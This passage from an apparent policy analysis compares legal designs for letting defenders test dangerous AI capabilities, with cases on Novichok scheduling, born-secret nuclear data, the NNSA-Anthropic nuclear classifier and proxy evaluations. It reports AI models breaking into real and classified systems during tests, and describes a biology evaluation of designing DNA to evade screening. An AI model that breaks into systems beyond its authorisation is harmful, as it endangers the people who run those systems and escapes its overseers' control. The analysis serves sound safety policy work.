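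A cap also depends on an up-to-date list. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed by Soviet scientists. Novichoks were not on Schedule 1 at the time. Using one as a weapon was still illegal, because the treaty bans the hostile use of any toxic chemical, but Schedule 1's limits and declaration requirements did not apply to countries that made Novichoks for protection.

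Those countries had a good reason to make them. To identify an unknown poison with confidence, chemists compare their measurements with a reference, and the best reference comes from a known sample. But making samples quietly did political damage. Russia's foreign ministry suggested that the Salisbury poison might have come from Britain, Sweden, Slovakia or the Czech Republic. Czech ministers rejected this, but in May 2018 President Miloš Zeman said that a Czech military institute had made and destroyed a small amount of a Novichok the year before. This helped Russia to spread doubt about who had poisoned the Skripals, although it was not evidence of who had done it. A sample made in a declared and inspected facility would have been much less useful to Russia.

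In 2019, the treaty's members changed the list for the first time, adding three families of chemicals and one individual chemical, according to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). The additions included Novichoks. OPCW (2020) confirms that the existing declaration rules for Schedule 1 apply to the new entries. A government that makes Novichok for a detector must now follow the same limits that apply to older nerve agents.

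The design would work badly in most of the other cases, because a laboratory can grow a few bacteria into billions and anyone can copy a file. An authorised tester could accept a limit of 100 generated abuse images, but an inspector who counted them would not know how many copies had already been sent elsewhere.

### Nuclear secrets and testing by the state

In the United States, a document normally becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is an exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, such information is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call it "born secret". Congress wanted to stop the bomb from spreading, and a design that a private scientist works out alone could help another country as much as a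 stolen government file.

Courts have not settled whether this can constitutionally bind someone who has never seen a secret document. In 1979, a judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, although its author said it came from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

The rule makes it hard for an AI company to test its own model. If the model correctly works out a secret detail, the transcript may be Restricted Data, and the company's engineers probably lack the clearance to read it and an approved computer to store it on. They also cannot grade the model's answers without knowing the right ones, and a government expert who told them which answers were correct would be revealing the secret.

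The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after US nuclear weapons, can do both. It began assessing Anthropic's models in April 2024. That October, President Biden asked the department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings (Axios, *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, 2024). Marina Favaro, who oversees national security policy at Anthropic, told WIRED that the company had put a version of Claude in a Top Secret environment for the NNSA to test (Briefly, *Anthropic Has a Plan*).

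After a year of this testing, the two organisations built a detector for dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how they did so without exchanging secrets or customers' data:

1. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that separate weapons work from ordinary questions about energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that it could share.
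2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some dangerous and some harmless, using examples from the NNSA, and ran them through the classifier.
4. The NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels, and Anthropic made improvements before repeating the test.

The detector caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Its only errors were missed dangerous prompts, so dividing the overall error rate (3.8%) by the miss rate (5.2%) gives the share of test prompts that were dangerous, about 73%. Almost all real conversations about nuclear subjects, by contrast, are innocent.

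The absence of false alarms in the test is weaker evidence of the detector's accuracy than it seems. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts, which suggests that only about 80 were harmless. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have a 45% chance of getting all 80 right, but it would raise about 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations.

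When Anthropic tried the detector on a portion of real conversations, it raised some false alarms, such as flagging people who were discussing news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The detector also caught Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running. Catching the red team is better evidence than the results on artificial prompts, but it does not show whether the detector would catch a foreign specialist who asks for one small detail at a time.

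### What happened after the detector

In August 2025, Anthropic said it would share the approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Nuclear testing across companies was patchy at the time. That same week, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) stated that the company did not evaluate the model's nuclear capabilities. OpenAI had earlier recruited nine outside specialists to probe a version of its o1 model that had no safety training. Such a panel can judge whether a model helps with publicly known steps, but its members could not lawfully tell people without clearance that a secret answer was correct.

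State testing also depends on the state and the company staying on good terms. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months because the company would not let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) noted that Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons.

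*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that, according to an NNSA spokesperson, the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the technology. The department does not appear to have announced the result, so it is unclear whether the nuclear testing continued. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Neither the review nor the label had to do with whether the nuclear tests were useful. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the company's challenge to the label failed in September.

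The NNSA has since gained better facilities. In June, it announced a cloud computing system, built with Amazon, for Secret and Restricted Data (NNSA, 2026). Such a system could hold models from several companies if the companies and the government agreed.

A government can also use its authority to test a model on its own computers. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports a US official's account of such tests, which no outsider could lawfully have run. The official said that one of Anthropic's models had found vulnerabilities in classified systems. Senator Mark Warner had already told a hearing on 11 June, citing the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), that the model broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, and neither appears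 to have published the results. Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

### The six designs scored

The table scores each design from the defenders' and the public's point of view, so "high" is always good. Speed means how soon a defender can lawfully start. Accountability means how easily somebody outside the project can check the work and punish abuse. The scores are judgements based on the cases, not measurements.

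| Design | Speed | Breadth of defenders covered | Resistance to impostors | Legal certainty | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose defence | High | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Prior authorisation | Low | Low | High | High | High |
| Non-prosecution policy | High | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Contractual safe harbour | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantity cap with inspection | Low | Low | High | High | High |
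| Testing by the state | Low | Low | High | High | Low |

The purpose defence and the non-prosecution policy get the same scores but have different weaknesses. A court must apply a defence that the legislature has enacted, whatever the current government thinks of the researcher, but the researcher may have to stand trial to use it. A non-prosecution policy is meant to spare the researcher a trial, but it works only as long as prosecutors follow it.

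The high accountability score for prior authorisation assumes that the government attaches conditions to approvals and checks that they are met. Without inspections, the score should be low. State testing scores low because officials can keep both the method and the results secret. This secrecy is unavoidable for weapon designs, but it also lets officials hide a careless test.

A contractual safe harbour does little to keep impostors out, but this matters mainly when the promise also stops the company from closing accounts.

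Some of the low scores for speed come from poor administration, and a government could improve them by setting a deadline for decisions or approving testers before a ban takes effect. The low scores for breadth are harder to fix, because these designs reduce danger by limiting the number of people involved. A government can widen access to secret information by extending recognised levels of clearance to more people, but Kale and colleagues point out that no such levels exist for CSAM.

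### Proxy tests when there is no exemption

Defenders without an exemption can run a lawful proxy test or do nothing. Kale and colleagues found that AI developers report doing one or the other when they consider testing image models for CSAM. A proxy test requires no permission and carries no risk of prison, so it is faster and safer for the tester than any of the six designs, but its results are hard to interpret.

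Mai and colleagues give two reasons why a detector that works on a proxy might fail on the real thing. A model's weights may represent the forbidden content differently from the proxy, and offenders may customise their models in ways that the proxy cannot imitate. Researchers who use only proxies cannot check whether their detector works on the real thing.

Even a proxy that looks close to the real task can mislead. One of Anthropic's biology evaluations asks a model to design DNA fragments that could get past the screening of DNA orders and assemble into a virus. Nobody makes the virus, so software scores the designs. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that the software may reject workable designs and pass others that would not produce a functional virus. The company doubts that the results are a meaningful proxy and plans to retire the test.

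The artificial prompts for the nuclear detector were also a proxy for conversations that the NNSA could not share and Anthropic did not want to expose. They were more useful because Anthropic could then test the detector on real conversations and correct it.

### Twenty approved testers or 500 researchers

The choice between prior authorisation and a purpose defence is partly a question of numbers. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

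Suppose a country bans a dangerous type of AI tool but wants defenders to keep finding faults in safeguards against it. Under prior authorisation, the government approves 20 full-time testers after nine months, and each finds one serious fault a month. Under a purpose defence, 500 people can start at once. Five of them are impostors, and 200 of the 495 honest researchers are willing to risk prosecution. These 200 work part-time with poorer equipment, so each finds one serious fault every ten months.

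Let *n* be the number of honest people who take part, *r* the number of faults each finds per month, and *t* the number of months they work. Let *k* be the number of impostors and *h* the harm each one causes, measured by how many discovered faults it would take to make up for it. The net benefit is:

*n* × *r* × *t* − *k* × *h*

Over two years, the approved testers work for 15 months and find 20 × 1 × 15 = 300 faults, while the volunteers work for all 24 months and find 200 × 0.1 × 24 = 480. If each impostor does enough harm to cancel out ten discovered faults, the purpose defence has a net benefit of 430 faults, well above the approved testers' 300. But this result is sensitive to several assumptions.

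| Assumption changed | Prior authorisation | Purpose defence | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 430 | Purpose defence |
| Approval takes one month | 460 | 430 | Prior authorisation |
| Only 100 honest researchers take part | 300 | 190 | Prior authorisation |
| Each impostor cancels 50 faults | 300 | 230 | Prior authorisation |
| Each impostor cancels 50 faults, and approval takes 18 months | 120 | 230 | Purpose defence |

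With the other assumptions unchanged, prior authorisation becomes the better choice if approval takes less than two and a half months, if fewer than 146 honest researchers take part, or if each impostor does enough harm to offset the discovery of more than 36 faults. The government controls the approval time directly, and it can influence the number of researchers by making the defence clearer or giving prosecutors the burden of disproving it. The harm each impostor does depends mostly on the capability. An impostor with a voice-cloning program might steal some money, but one with a modified virus could cause more harm than any number of discovered faults could offset.

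The example simplifies in ways that favour each side. The 200 volunteers would probably find some of the same faults, reducing their total, and if half their discoveries were duplicates, prior authorisation would come out ahead. But some impostors would break the law under any exemption, so only the extra harm that the purpose defence makes possible should count against it.

It also assumes that honest tests do no damage and that approved testers never leak anything. The first assumption is wrong for CSAM, because 200 people testing image models would create many more abuse images than 20 people would. The second is wrong for any scheme that lasts long enough. If a leak from the approved group cancelled out 200 faults, the group's net benefit would be only 100.

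### What anyone has measured

Nobody appears to have measured all the quantities in that formula for a real exemption. The evidence from the cases is uneven:

| | Counted or documented | Supported only by testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake | Laboratories and people approved to handle listed pathogens | Use of purpose defences and safe harbours |
| Delay | Dates of the British testing defence and the 2014 pause | Scientists' accounts of waiting for clearance or samples |
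| Abuse | Reported losses of pathogens, and AI tests that broke into real companies | Fears that impostors would exploit a testing exemption |
| Harm prevented | Nothing | Claims by companies, officials and researchers |

Use of an exemption is easiest to count when people have to register, as American scientists do before they handle listed pathogens. Nobody registers to rely on a purpose defence or a non-prosecution policy, so successful use leaves no record. A lack of prosecutions could mean that the defence works, that researchers are too frightened to do the research, or that prosecutors are not interested.

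The delays are well documented but not all comparable, because setting up a new scheme, as Britain is doing, takes longer than approving another tester under an existing scheme. The nine months in the example may therefore be too long for an established scheme and too short for a new one.

Most evidence of abuse involves organisations that already had permission, such as the federal laboratory linked to the 2001 anthrax letters and the AI companies whose models broke into real systems. None of these cases shows how often an impostor would exploit a purpose defence, because they involved insiders or authorised testers.

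Prevented harm is the hardest to measure because that requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic's partners counted the software flaws they found, but not the attacks their repairs stopped. Anthropic has reported that the nuclear detector caught the company's own red team, but not that it stopped anyone from building a weapon. The Stanford interviews about CSAM testing and the informal accounts from AI evaluators are also testimony and don't measure prevented harm.

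A government that introduces an exemption could collect much of the missing evidence cheaply. It could publish the number of applications, refusals and approvals, the time each decision took, and every known leak. For a purpose defence, it could survey universities and companies before and after the change about which projects they had abandoned. The British testing scheme has not started, so ministers could still require its testers to record this information from the first day.
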